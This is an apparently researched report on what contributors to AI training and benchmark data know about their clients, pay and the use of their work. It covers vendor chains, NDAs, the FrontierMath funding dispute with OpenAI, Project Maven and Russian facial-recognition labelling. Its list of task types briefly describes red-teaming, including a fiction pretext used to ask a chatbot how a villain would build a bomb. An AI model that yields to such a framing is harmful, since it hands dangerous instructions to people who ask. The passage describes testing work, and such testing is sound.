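# What expert contributors to AI training and evaluation data are entitled to know

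## Who supplies expert data for AI, and how does the work reach them?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) pay people to make data that the open web does not supply. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn language mostly from existing text, but developers also need people to write example answers, compare replies, set problems and look for faults. Physicians, lawyers, mathematicians and journalists do this work. People without special credentials also contribute, labeling images or rating search results for a fraction of the pay. Here, a "contributor" is anyone who makes or judges data by hand to train or test an AI system, whatever the pay or contract. A "data worker" is a contributor whom a vendor, platform or outsourcing firm pays to label, write, rate or moderate content.

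Many contributors see their task but never learn which company ordered it, who will own the result or whether it will make AI systems more capable. The information anyone could give them depends first on how the trade in expert data works.

### What contributors make

Labelling is the older kind of data work. For example, an annotator marks every cyclist in a street photograph so that a driving system can learn to tell cyclists from pedestrians. Work on language models takes more varied forms, and six matter most here.

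- Model answers. The contributor writes the reply that the model ought to give. A physician might draft the ideal response to a patient who wants to stop taking a blood-pressure drug.
- Preference ratings. The contributor reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. A journalist might compare two summaries of a court ruling; the Reuters Institute, in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, describes such judging of clarity, accuracy and structure as editorial work.
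- Grading rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for marking replies. A lawyer might award three points for noticing that a lease has no break clause and deduct two for relying on a repealed statute.
- Practice tasks for agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out work in many steps with software tools. Former bankers might invent a company, fill its folders with emails and spreadsheets, and ask the agent for a revenue forecast.
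- Benchmark problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to measure what AI models can do. A mathematician might contribute a hard problem whose answer is a single large number, so that a computer can check it.
- Red-team prompts. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that its faults can come to light. A tester might claim to be writing a novel and ask how the villain would build a bomb. Silva (2026), in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts testing chatbots for instructions on violence or self-harm among the jobs that data workers increasingly do.

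*Humans in the AI loop*, by the campaign group Privacy International, divides the workforce into generic labellers, who have long been more common, and subject experts such as doctors and lawyers. These categories describe the tasks well, but not the people who do them. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who has studied data work for more than ten years, says in the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) that companies have always recruited people with master's degrees and doctorates, often for very simple labelling. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan data worker, says in the same article that an annotator with a PhD earns the same as other annotators. Expertise therefore does not always bring higher pay, and a contributor's need for information does not necessarily depend on either.

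### How developers use the work

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text without hand-made labels. The model predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model by pairing prompts with exemplary answers and adjusting the weights again to make similar replies more likely.

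Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the preference ratings. The developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, on many comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer, and then trains the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers can use rubrics and practice tasks in a similar way, with a checklist or an automatic check providing the score.

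In benchmark testing, the developer or an outside tester runs the model on a fixed set of problems and reports how well it did, without changing the model's weights. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits professionals for AI companies, has a benchmark called the AI Productivity Index, or APEX. According to Fortune (2026), APEX covers medicine, management consulting, investment banking and law, and Mercor's contractors help write its tasks and grading rubrics.

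Mercor also sells training data. This matters for contributors because writing a problem, solution or rubric is the same work whether the buyer plans to train a model with it or test one. If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's problems, the model may score well only because it has already seen them. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions they withhold from the developer being tested. Even a problem that nobody trains on can guide development, since the developer can use a bad score to decide what kind of data to buy next.

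### From AI company to contributor

AI companies rarely employ expert contributors directly. A vendor is a firm that recruits contributors and sells their output to clients, the companies or agencies that order and receive the data. In a study published with the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors. Amazon used 18, and Google and Microsoft used 15 each. She worked from public sources, so the true numbers are probably higher.

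Some of what an AI company knows about the data it orders is lost before the request reaches the experts. For example, researchers might notice that their model does badly at organic synthesis and order new chemistry problems. They know which model it is, how large the gap is, and whether the problems are for training or testing. Some months later, they may also know how much the scores changed.

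The vendor receives a specification that sets the number of problems, their format and difficulty, the deadline and the price. It normally knows who its customer is, but it does not need to know how the data will change the model, and it may have little idea whether a second order will follow. Silva reports that Appen, one of the large vendors, has said its main customers can shift their spending priorities rapidly and make its revenue unpredictable. Outsiders are told even less, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which human annotation services they used.

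The work then goes to a platform, the website where contributors find tasks, log their time and collect their pay. The vendor often owns the platform and runs it under another name. Scale AI has Outlier and Remotasks, and Toloka has Mindrift. The task pages show instructions, time limits and pay rates, but often omit the client's name and sometimes the vendor's too. A 2023 investigation by The Verge, summarised by Privacy International, found that some Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, and that neither firm's website mentioned the other.

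A chemist at the end of the chain opens her dashboard and finds a code name, a page of instructions, worked examples, a pay rate and perhaps a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to reveal specified information. She can infer that someone wants to improve a model's ability in chemistry or measure it. The labellers in Kenya could infer less, and some sorted clothing, pedestrians or lines of dialogue without knowing what kind of system the labels would train.

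Clients can learn more about experts than experts can learn about clients. Mindrift advertises to clients that if they ask for 50 cybersecurity experts, it will already have found and vetted them. Plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that the company monitors its contractors' computers, shares that data with clients and uses recorded job interviews to train AI models, according to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. Even if those allegations are false, a client can buy assurance about the chemist's degrees and work history, while she may not know the client's name.

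Not every job passes through each of these links. Outsourcing firms such as Sama typically employ or contract their workers, whereas crowdwork platforms treat theirs as independent contractors and pay by the task or project. Microsoft has long hosted its own task platform, which vendors such as Appen connect to. For benchmarks, a research group may recruit the experts itself and pay them with money from a sponsor, who funds the work and may or may not also be the client. Contributors to such a project may know who hired them but not who funded it.

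### How many people, and for what pay

Most workforce figures come from the companies that sell the labour. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which attributes the payroll figure to the company. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) also puts the number of Mercor's experts in the tens of thousands and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the companies they work for. In August 2025, the Pulitzer Center reported that Outlier had more than 100,000 workers and that Mindrift had announced 10,000 members that July. Amazon's promotional material, which Silva quotes, offers access to more than 500,000 independent contractors through Mechanical Turk, its general marketplace for small online tasks.

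Adding these up would give a meaningless total, because the same people join several platforms (Kinyua has worked for more than 20) and membership doesn't guarantee work. Mindrift placed over 5,770 job advertisements under only 238 different titles between mid-March and mid-July 2025, while members described waiting weeks or months for a task. A large pool helps a vendor win contracts whether or not all its members have work.

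Advertisements offer specialists very high pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October 2026. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the upper rates at $150 an hour and beyond, and describes the workers as laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who want a second income. Mercor's guide for applicants, under the heading *Economics*, gives a range of $12 to more than $200.

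Pay for expert work depends on more than credentials. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, tracks advertised offers. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

Advertised rates also overstate what most people take home. Mercor's figures work out to about $133 per contractor per day, or about $930 a week. Fortune reports that some people in this work log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. The average would be $93 an hour for a 10-hour week and $23 for a 40-hour week, so $400 an hour cannot be anywhere near typical. Some people do earn well, such as a playwright making $10,000 a month whom Josh Dzieza met for a feature in The Verge, excerpted by Longreads.

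The best figures on low-paid data work in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Adding three unpaid hours to the 29 would lower the hourly wage to about $13.60. The sample is small and the union has a case to make, so the figures may not represent all US data workers, but the median wage is well within Mercor's own range.

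Pay in poorer countries is even lower, though the lowest figures are older. Privacy International cites $2 an hour or less for Kenyan annotators, from reports published in 2023 and 2024, compared with $10 to $25 for the same type of work in the United States. Mindrift says its rates depend on local living costs as well as expertise and language, and it pays only for tasks completed accurately.

### Five things a contributor might want to know

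The question "What is this work for?" includes several questions, and someone who can answer one of them may be unable to answer another.

1. Who pays? The answer names the client and, where someone else funds the work, the sponsor. The customer can matter more than the task: in 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that Toloka had supplied training data for the Russian government's surveillance technology, as the Pulitzer Center recounts.
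2. Who owns and sees the work? Ownership settles who may sell or reuse it, and access settles who can learn from it. AI companies care about this on their own account. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google moved to cut its ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep Meta from seeing its data and priorities.
3. What is it for? The work may go into training, testing or a particular product. The question also takes in downstream use, meaning whatever happens to a contribution after delivery, including resale and reuse.
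4. What does it do to AI capabilities? The capability effect is the difference a contribution makes to what AI systems can do, or to how soon they can do it. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36 per cent to replace their own. Those answers record what workers expect, and the size of any effect is a separate matter.
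5. What risks does the contributor run? Some concern privacy: Mercor faced at least seven class actions after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Others come from the material itself. In May 2024, 97 workers in Nairobi wrote to President Biden about days spent viewing murder, child abuse and rape for less than $2 an hour.

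A contract can settle ownership without naming the client. A client that discloses it will train on the data may still be unable to say what the training will achieve. Not every answer is a material fact, meaning one that would change whether, or on what terms, a reasonable contributor would take the work. An attorney paid $400 an hour may need the client's name most, because she might be suing that company in another matter, while a moderator in Nairobi first needs to know what will be on the screen.

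## What were the FrontierMath mathematicians told, and what were they not told?

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, paid mathematicians to write the problems, with funding from OpenAI. In 2024 many of the writers knew they were working for Epoch but did not know that OpenAI was funding the project. The case is unusually well documented because Epoch later published the main terms of its contract with OpenAI and admitted mistakes.

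### From the pilot to the paper

Epoch AI disclosed in a footnote to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) that Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, funded a pilot. An adviser to the pilot later recalled recommending research-level problems because the team had been focusing on problems at the level of mathematical olympiads, which are contests for school students. Epoch then approached several possible funders for a full-scale version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

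More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems. Epoch AI advertised $300 to $1,000 a problem, depending on quality, and full-time contributors could also earn a base rate of $2,000 a month. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a researcher in the right field needs several hours to solve a typical problem and several days to solve the hardest. Someone who spent ten hours devising a $500 problem would earn $50 an hour.

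The mathematicians signed NDAs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, these covered only the confidentiality of the problems. To prevent leaks, Epoch also told contributors not to discuss problems by email and not to use Overleaf or Colab, online services for writing mathematical documents and running code. One contractor later said it was commonly believed that only Epoch would hold the questions and run the tests. The precautions were sensible for a benchmark, but they probably strengthened that belief.

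Epoch released a paper on the benchmark on 7 November 2024, when the best models could solve less than 2 per cent of the problems. The paper's first four versions did not mention OpenAI. Press coverage said the problems were being kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Readers could not have known that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and was entitled to see most of the solutions.

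### The o3 announcement and the replies

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and reported that it had solved 25.2 per cent of FrontierMath. About seven hours before the announcement, Epoch had posted a fifth version of its paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not specify in the footnote that the support was money, or that OpenAI owned problems and had solutions. Epoch also did not write to its contributors that day, so a mathematician who had no reason to reread the paper would have missed the footnote.

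In January 2025, an Epoch contractor with the username Meemi made the matter public in a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety. Meemi wrote that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, and believed that even some of the paper's named authors did not know about it. Meemi argued that people deciding whether to work on a benchmark should know that their work might help make AI more capable.

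Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, but had not done so systematically and had not named the lab. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on them.

Commenters urged him to get that agreement in writing. One contributor to the benchmark replied that even a written promise would offer little reassurance, because it was unclear how anyone would check it and developers often don't notice what they are training on. The mathematicians were in a weak position because the promise was between two other parties, nobody had written it down, and most contributors had not known that one was needed.

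Outside critics were more interested in o3's score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that he believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on a holdout set it was still developing. Besiroglu's apology had given the impression that this set already existed.

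By 21 January, OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about training. A few days later, Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. His statement went further than the verbal agreement by also ruling out the use of test results to guide development, but it covered only those two models. His claim is fairly plausible because Epoch began creating the problems in about September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use them before December.

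### The terms

Epoch's January statement set out four terms.

- Ownership. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- Access. OpenAI receives the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems. For those it receives the statements but not the solutions.
- Sharing. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions and answers to anyone else.
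- Publicity. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement. It asked ahead of the November announcement and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement.

The ban on training is not among these terms, so it seems to have remained a verbal agreement. Contributors would have been least likely to guess the third term. A mathematician who had heard that "an AI company" was sponsoring the work might have assumed that every developer would be tested under the same conditions, but OpenAI could study the problems and its competitors could not.

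The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that the holdout set offered little protection because OpenAI would have the 50 problem statements and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. He was right that this was a weakness, though he had no evidence that OpenAI had done it or planned to. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. This was too pessimistic, since Epoch went on to run and publish its own evaluations of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discusses why Epoch's results differ from OpenAI's. One possible reason is that OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290.

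### Did the contract forbid Epoch to tell them?

Besiroglu wrote in his apology that the contract specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Days later, Epoch AI wrote in its official statement that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

If Besiroglu's version is right and complete, Epoch's staff could not have told mathematicians that OpenAI was paying without breaking the contract. OpenAI would then share the blame for requiring silence, and Epoch's main error would have been agreeing to it. Besiroglu took that view himself, writing that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. If the official version is right, Epoch could have disclosed the funding at any time by adding one sentence to its recruitment emails, and it alone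 was responsible for not doing so.

The two versions are consistent if "the funding source" meant OpenAI's name. The contract would then have barred Epoch from naming the company but allowed it to mention an unnamed AI developer. Besiroglu's remark that some mathematicians had heard about lab funding fits this reading.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, gave a third account in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025). He wrote that Epoch had made the mistake of disclosing its OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. If Epoch named OpenAI to those contributors while the project was under way, his account contradicts Besiroglu's statement that it did not name the lab. If Epoch only confirmed that some AI company was paying, all three accounts are consistent.

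On the narrow reading, which seems the most likely, Epoch is mostly responsible for many contributors not knowing that an AI company was paying. OpenAI shares responsibility for keeping its name out of public view until the o3 announcement. It is harder to say who is responsible for the silence about access, because Epoch did not address in its official statement whether it could have told contributors about that. By 20 December, OpenAI had agreed to public disclosure of its support, so the contract cannot explain why contributors still had to learn of it from a footnote or, a month later, from a forum.

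### Three complaints

Critics of FrontierMath often treated hidden funding, hidden access and a misleading impression of purpose as one complaint. The evidence is stronger for some of these problems than for others, and they would have required different remedies.

The complaint about funding is the best supported, since Epoch conceded it. How much the funding mattered to contributors is less certain, but it nearly led at least one of them to withdraw. In a comment under *Some Lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath Debacle*, another LessWrong post, a contributing mathematician wrote that it had been clear from the start, reading between the lines, that the project had an industry sponsor and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. This mathematician thought the project struck a worse balance between making AI safer and making it more capable than their other research did, and drafted an email withdrawing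 from it. They never sent the email and later felt that staying had been the right decision. Other contributors may not have followed the AI industry closely enough to guess the sponsor.

Funding could also affect the fee a mathematician would accept. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* shows that Epoch received $4.1 million in April 2024 from the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. A mathematician who looked Epoch up that year would have found a charity-backed research group, and might have accepted a lower fee from it than from OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong raised this possibility, though no contributor is known to have set a fee that way.

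The main evidence that access mattered to contributors comes from Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford. She wrote on X in January 2025 that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. She wrote that most of them were not sure they would have contributed if they had known.

Six people are at most a tenth of the contributors. Hong did not name them or explain how she found them, and people who were upset may have been more willing to talk. They were also answering a hypothetical question during a public dispute, and being unsure about contributing is not the same as refusing. Her account therefore doesn't show what share of the mathematicians would have declined. But it does make it hard to argue that no reasonable contributor would care about exclusive access, which looks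 like a material fact for some of them.

Jason Rute, an AI researcher who works on theorem proving, thought the critics were too hard on Epoch. In *Open open benchmarks*, a forum thread started by Ericson (2025), he agreed that Epoch had made a huge mistake. But he pointed out that most benchmarks had been public until recently, and that people had loosely trusted developers not to train on those either. This is a good reply to anyone who takes access as proof that OpenAI cheated, but a weaker one to the mathematicians. Someone who writes for a public benchmark knows that every company will see the problems, whereas these contributors had followed strict secrecy rules and had reason to expect that no company would. Access may also help a developer that keeps its promise not to train on the problems, because it can run the test as often as it likes while building a model.

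The complaint about purpose is the weakest. Some people on LessWrong believed that contributors had joined to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities that would stay independent of the companies it was meant to monitor. Epoch had presented FrontierMath as a test of advanced mathematical ability, and the belief that it was a safety project seems to have come from Epoch's reputation and the number of people around it who worry about AI risk. In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that Epoch's staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society, that the organisation was neutral on the question, and that it would take on projects that speed AI up if their main purpose was public understanding. That statement would have been useful to contributors with safety concerns a year earlier. Even so, Epoch's failure to correct a false impression is a lesser fault than a false statement would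 have been.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a different complaint, about publicity. He had said in *Science* that if AI could get anywhere on the dataset, it was "game over for mathematicians". About a quarter of the problems later turned out to be at olympiad or undergraduate level, and he wrote in Ericson's thread that he had been tricked and that it was all a publicity stunt. He needed to know how hard the problems were as well as who the sponsor was.

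### What later contributors could find out

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised that all future contributors would be able to learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would disclose both publicly. In June it added that it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies access on equal terms.

Tier 4, a set of 50 still harder problems that OpenAI had also commissioned, was the first test. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a weekend meeting in Berkeley in May 2025 where 30 mathematicians did part of the work. Participants signed an NDA requiring them to communicate only through the encrypted messaging app Signal. A contributor earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. The secrecy was at least as strict as before and the fee much higher, but the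 sponsor was no longer hidden. Epoch AI names OpenAI as the financial supporter on the meeting's web page and explains that the company has the FrontierMath datasets for evaluations, except for some held-out problems.

That page covers most of what the 2024 contributors had not known. It does not address ownership or mention that OpenAI was the only AI company with access, which Epoch stated in June, after the meeting. Mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems without attending the meeting may have had to rely on Epoch's January statement or on whatever Epoch told them individually.

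Epoch changed the arrangement for its next benchmark, Open Problems, which consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot version, opens by acknowledging a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The problems are public, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution is correct. It promised to grant access uniformly and never exclusively.

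Under the announced terms, contributors also remain free to work on the problems they submit, which come from their own research. A company that buys the verifiers must tell Epoch and the contributor if its AI system solves a problem, and it shares publication rights with them. The terms Epoch published in January 2025 contained nothing comparable for the people who wrote the original problems.

When the full Open Problems benchmark launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only organisation that had bought access to the verifiers, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Epoch puts the proceeds towards the cost of the benchmark, which is mostly pay for mathematicians, so OpenAI's money still reaches them. This time, Epoch owns the problems, a competitor can buy the same access, and prospective contributors can read all this on Epoch's page for the benchmark. They can't learn in advance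 who else will buy access, and by agreeing to write for Open Problems they agree to sales to "any party".

Epoch also continues to disclose on the original benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment next to the results and said it had signed no NDA.

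Epoch AI's disclosures still have gaps. Its list of funders gives no amounts for OpenAI, omits donations under $70,000, and may omit commercial engagements under $30,000. The information can also be scattered, as it was for a recent review of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that this AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in May 2026. In June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. The funding page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026, presumably the same work, but the benchmark's changelog records the corrections without mentioning who paid. A mathematician whose problem was corrected or removed would need to compare the two pages to suspect that OpenAI had funded the check.

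In January 2025, Epoch promised contributors access to information, and its public pages largely provide that. In June it went further and said it planned to inform every contributor proactively. Confirming that it has done so would require evidence such as the invitations and contracts it sent to individual mathematicians, which are not public.

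## What do paid data workers know about their client and purpose?

The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath knew that Epoch AI had hired them and that their problems would test AI models. Many people who do data work through commercial platforms know less, but none of the main studies of data work measured what workers know, so the number is unclear. The evidence comes from journalists' investigations, interviews, and surveys mostly about pay and working conditions.

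### Code names, small tasks and long chains

Scale AI's platform Outlier gives its clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun. Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers interviewed more than 50 workers from Outlier and its competitors for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, and report that Outlier's workers mostly do not know who the clients are. One of them, a language specialist in western Europe, said the company strictly forbade workers to discuss their suspicions. That ban probably matters more than the code names, because workers who compare notes can sometimes identify a client that none of them could identify alone. The two reporters identified clients using an internal document that listed Google as a client and a Californian court case that mentioned Meta and OpenAI.

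Managers on one Mercor project called the customer only "the client". Katya, a contractor who worked on it, did not learn whose AI she was training or what the project was for. She enjoyed the work, was paid very well, and was saving for rent on an apartment. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Even a contractor who would happily work for any client can use the client's name to look for others who have worked for it and ask how long its projects tend to last.

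Low-paid projects have nicknames too. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) describes "Spoofy Doo", a project on the Telus platform that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Another project bought photos and short videos of people's driving licences, gun licences and passports, paying $25 to Americans, $9 to Brazilians and $7 to Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans. Neither listing named the buyer, and Appen did not answer Dias's questions about the purpose of such projects or their clients. Passport photos could be used to help banks detect forgeries or to help forgers deceive banks, and the people selling photos of their own passports could not tell which use the buyer intended.

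Vendors also divide work into pieces too small to reveal what it is for. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How your data ends up in AI training sets* (2024) describes street camera footage of a man in Moscow. Workers had to tag whether he "runs", "rides a bike" or performs "another action". A planner counting cyclists would need much the same tags as a police force watching protesters. Vendors may divide the work because short tasks are easier to hand out and check, not to keep its purpose secret, but workers still can't tell what the purpose is.

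Expert tasks are harder to split up like this. A Mercor contractor in California told Communications Workers of America researchers about training a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would, and said it felt like helping to eliminate recruiters. Anyone doing that job would notice what the model was supposed to learn.

Some data workers know who the client is even when they are hired through a chain of subcontractors. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies Google with people who rate AI answers. It employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, so a worker employed by the subcontractor Digitive has two companies, Digitive and GlobalLogic, between them and Google. Yet several Digitive and GlobalLogic workers in the same study knew that they worked on Google's products. Kirn Gill II, a rater at Telus, could explain how he compares the results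 of two versions of Google's search algorithm.

Some contractors doing better-paid work for Uber, which now sells AI training as well as car rides, also knew their client. Three of the four contractors Bitter (2026) interviewed for *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* had worked on projects for Google, including one to add AI replies to its search engine. Google seems willing to let some vendors' workers know whom they are working for, which weakens any claim that the trade can function only if clients stay anonymous.

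Non-disclosure agreements keep workers from finding out for themselves what they haven't been told. Outlier makes its contributors sign one, and Appen's terms prohibit workers from joining outside groups or chats to discuss confidential information. A Digitive worker complained that NDAs also hurt people's CVs, because they can't describe their work in detail. Whether or not a court would enforce these agreements, a worker who obeys them can only infer the client and purpose from her own tasks.

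### What the studies can tell us

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) is based on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Equidem, which investigates working conditions, conducted the interviews between August and October 2024, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. The most quoted figures are for workers who declined to speak: 75 of the 105 approached in Colombia (71 per cent) and 68 of the 110 approached in Kenya (62 per cent). Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), who both work with Equidem, report these figures in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*.

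Organisers and union leaders in those countries told Equidem that people declined because of NDAs. This is believable, since Ephantus Kanyugi of the Data Labelers Association in Kenya described workers arriving "shaking, terrified by what they've signed", and a Kenyan labeller called Onyango said his NDA kept him from sharing anything with his family. But the explanation is secondhand, and the people who declined may have had other reasons, such as lack of time, distrust of researchers, or fear of losing their jobs whatever their contracts said.

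The refusal rates also look less unusual beside AlgorithmWatch's experience. Bird and Schepers contacted more than 200 data workers and interviewed about 50, so around three quarters did not give an interview. The comparison is rough, because many of those workers had also signed NDAs and some may simply not have replied. To measure the effect of the NDAs, researchers would need to approach similar workers without NDAs in the same way.

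Refusals also don't measure what workers know. Equidem could connect 42 of its 113 interviewees to outsourcing firms working for Meta, 24 to firms working for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 17 to firms working for OpenAI. A moderator who spends her shift on TikTok videos can tell who the client is without being told. The interviews are good evidence that people are afraid to talk about their work, but little evidence of how many don't know whom it is for. Equidem published replies from Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI with the report. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

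The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity study came closer to the question of purpose. Of the 160 American data workers surveyed, 54 per cent were concerned about AI's role in surveillance and 47 per cent about its use to suppress free speech. In the accompanying comments, a worker who used Amazon's Mechanical Turk and other platforms recalled labelling satellite images and wondered what they were for. An Outlier worker, who did not know the purpose of the work either, assumed it would serve warfare and the police state.

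The researchers tested their questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it on social media and through worker networks between April and July 2025. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The researchers did not publish how many respondents knew who their client was.

Their recommendations include openness about how long projects will last, the chance of a permanent job, and the gap between a worker's wage and the price charged to the client, but not about the client's name or the use of the data. Many respondents worked for vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic and already knew that Google was the client, which may explain why other kinds of secrecy bothered them more.

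Research on the people who order data is scarcer. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews conducted between November 2022 and January 2023 with 52 Americans who had posted tasks on online platforms, 46 of them on Mechanical Turk. Thirty-eight had ordered the work for research and 14 for commercial products. The interviewers were mostly students in a graduate course, who found many of the participants through their own and their teachers' professional networks.

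These buyers knew little about the people they paid. Several thought of them as "the general public", one had no idea who was doing the tasks, and another called them strangers. The buyers put far more effort into catching cheats. One accepted only people whose previous customers had approved 99 per cent of their work, another recorded keystrokes, and a third set trick questions so difficult that workers called the buyer an "evil genius". Many of the academics expected workers to take a sincere interest in advancing knowledge, and disliked it when people clicked through quickly for the money. Workers can't easily take an interest in a study without knowing what it is about, but Rothschild and colleagues did not measure how much the buyers had explained.

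### Figure Eight and the Pentagon

In October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a data-labelling company that later became Figure Eight. The images were for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to develop software that would help Air Force analysts sort through drone video and choose targets. Crowd workers identified the objects in the images to train Google's software to tell buildings and other things apart. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed to The Intercept (2019) that the workers had not known they were working for Google or the military.

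Pleskow said customers could choose whether to identify themselves and usually stayed anonymous. A former worker said Figure Eight usually gave a reason for the task, such as that drawing boxes around a product would help machines recognise it. Such a reason can be true without revealing what the software is for, because software for a shopping site and software for choosing targets both need to recognise objects.

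Another former worker said that Figure Eight named the client in only a few cases, typically academic studies. If that was common elsewhere, the buyers Rothschild and colleagues interviewed were probably more open than the industry as a whole, because most of them were researchers.

Google's own employees learned about Maven in 2018. Several resigned, others protested openly, and the company announced it would not renew the contract after the first phase. Even they did not have all the facts at first. Executives told them the contract was worth $9 million, while internal documents showed Google expected it to grow to $250 million.

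The crowd workers, many of them in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, had much less opportunity to object. In September 2018 Pleskow said he was unaware of any discontent among them. That is weak evidence that they didn't mind, since a worker who read about Maven would have had trouble telling which of her past tasks, if any, were part of it. When The Intercept asked Google whether crowd workers were still contributing to the project, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not respond.

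### Toloka and Russian facial recognition

Workers who trained facial recognition for two Russian companies could often see the customer's name. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) reported that people on the Toloka platform had been doing tasks for NTechLab and Tevian since at least 2019. Both companies supply software to Moscow's public surveillance system, which checks faces against a watchlist. The European Union sanctioned the companies in July 2023 for their part in the detention of protesters and activists. The human rights organisation OVD-Info counted at least 19 people whom police detained after the system identified them, during the crackdown on gatherings in memory of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

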